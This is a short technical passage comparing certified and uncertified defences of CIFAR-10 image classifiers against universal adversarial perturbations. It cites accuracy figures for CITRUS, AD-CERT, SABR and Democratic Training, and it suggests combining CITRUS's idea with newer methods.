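On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CITRUS has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT (83.45% against 79.21%) and higher certified accuracy (66.98% against 65.08%). But its lead in certified accuracy may come from the verifier. SABR's certified accuracy at this budget is 62.84% when MN-BaB treats each image separately and 65.38% when RACoon uses the shared δ. A similar gain for AD-CERT would put its certified accuracy slightly above that of CITRUS.

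Defences without certificates have also improved. Democratic Training, Sun and colleagues' 2025 fine-tuning method, needs at most 5% of the training data and took an average of 19 minutes per network. Across seven networks, it raised average accuracy under targeted universal attacks from 12.6% to 69.3% and lowered standard accuracy by about 2 points. However, the 69.3% is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

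CITRUS's idea could be combined with the newer methods. For example, AD-CERT's student could train on the perturbations found for other images in the batch. This might preserve more standard accuracy, as it did with SABR's boxes.
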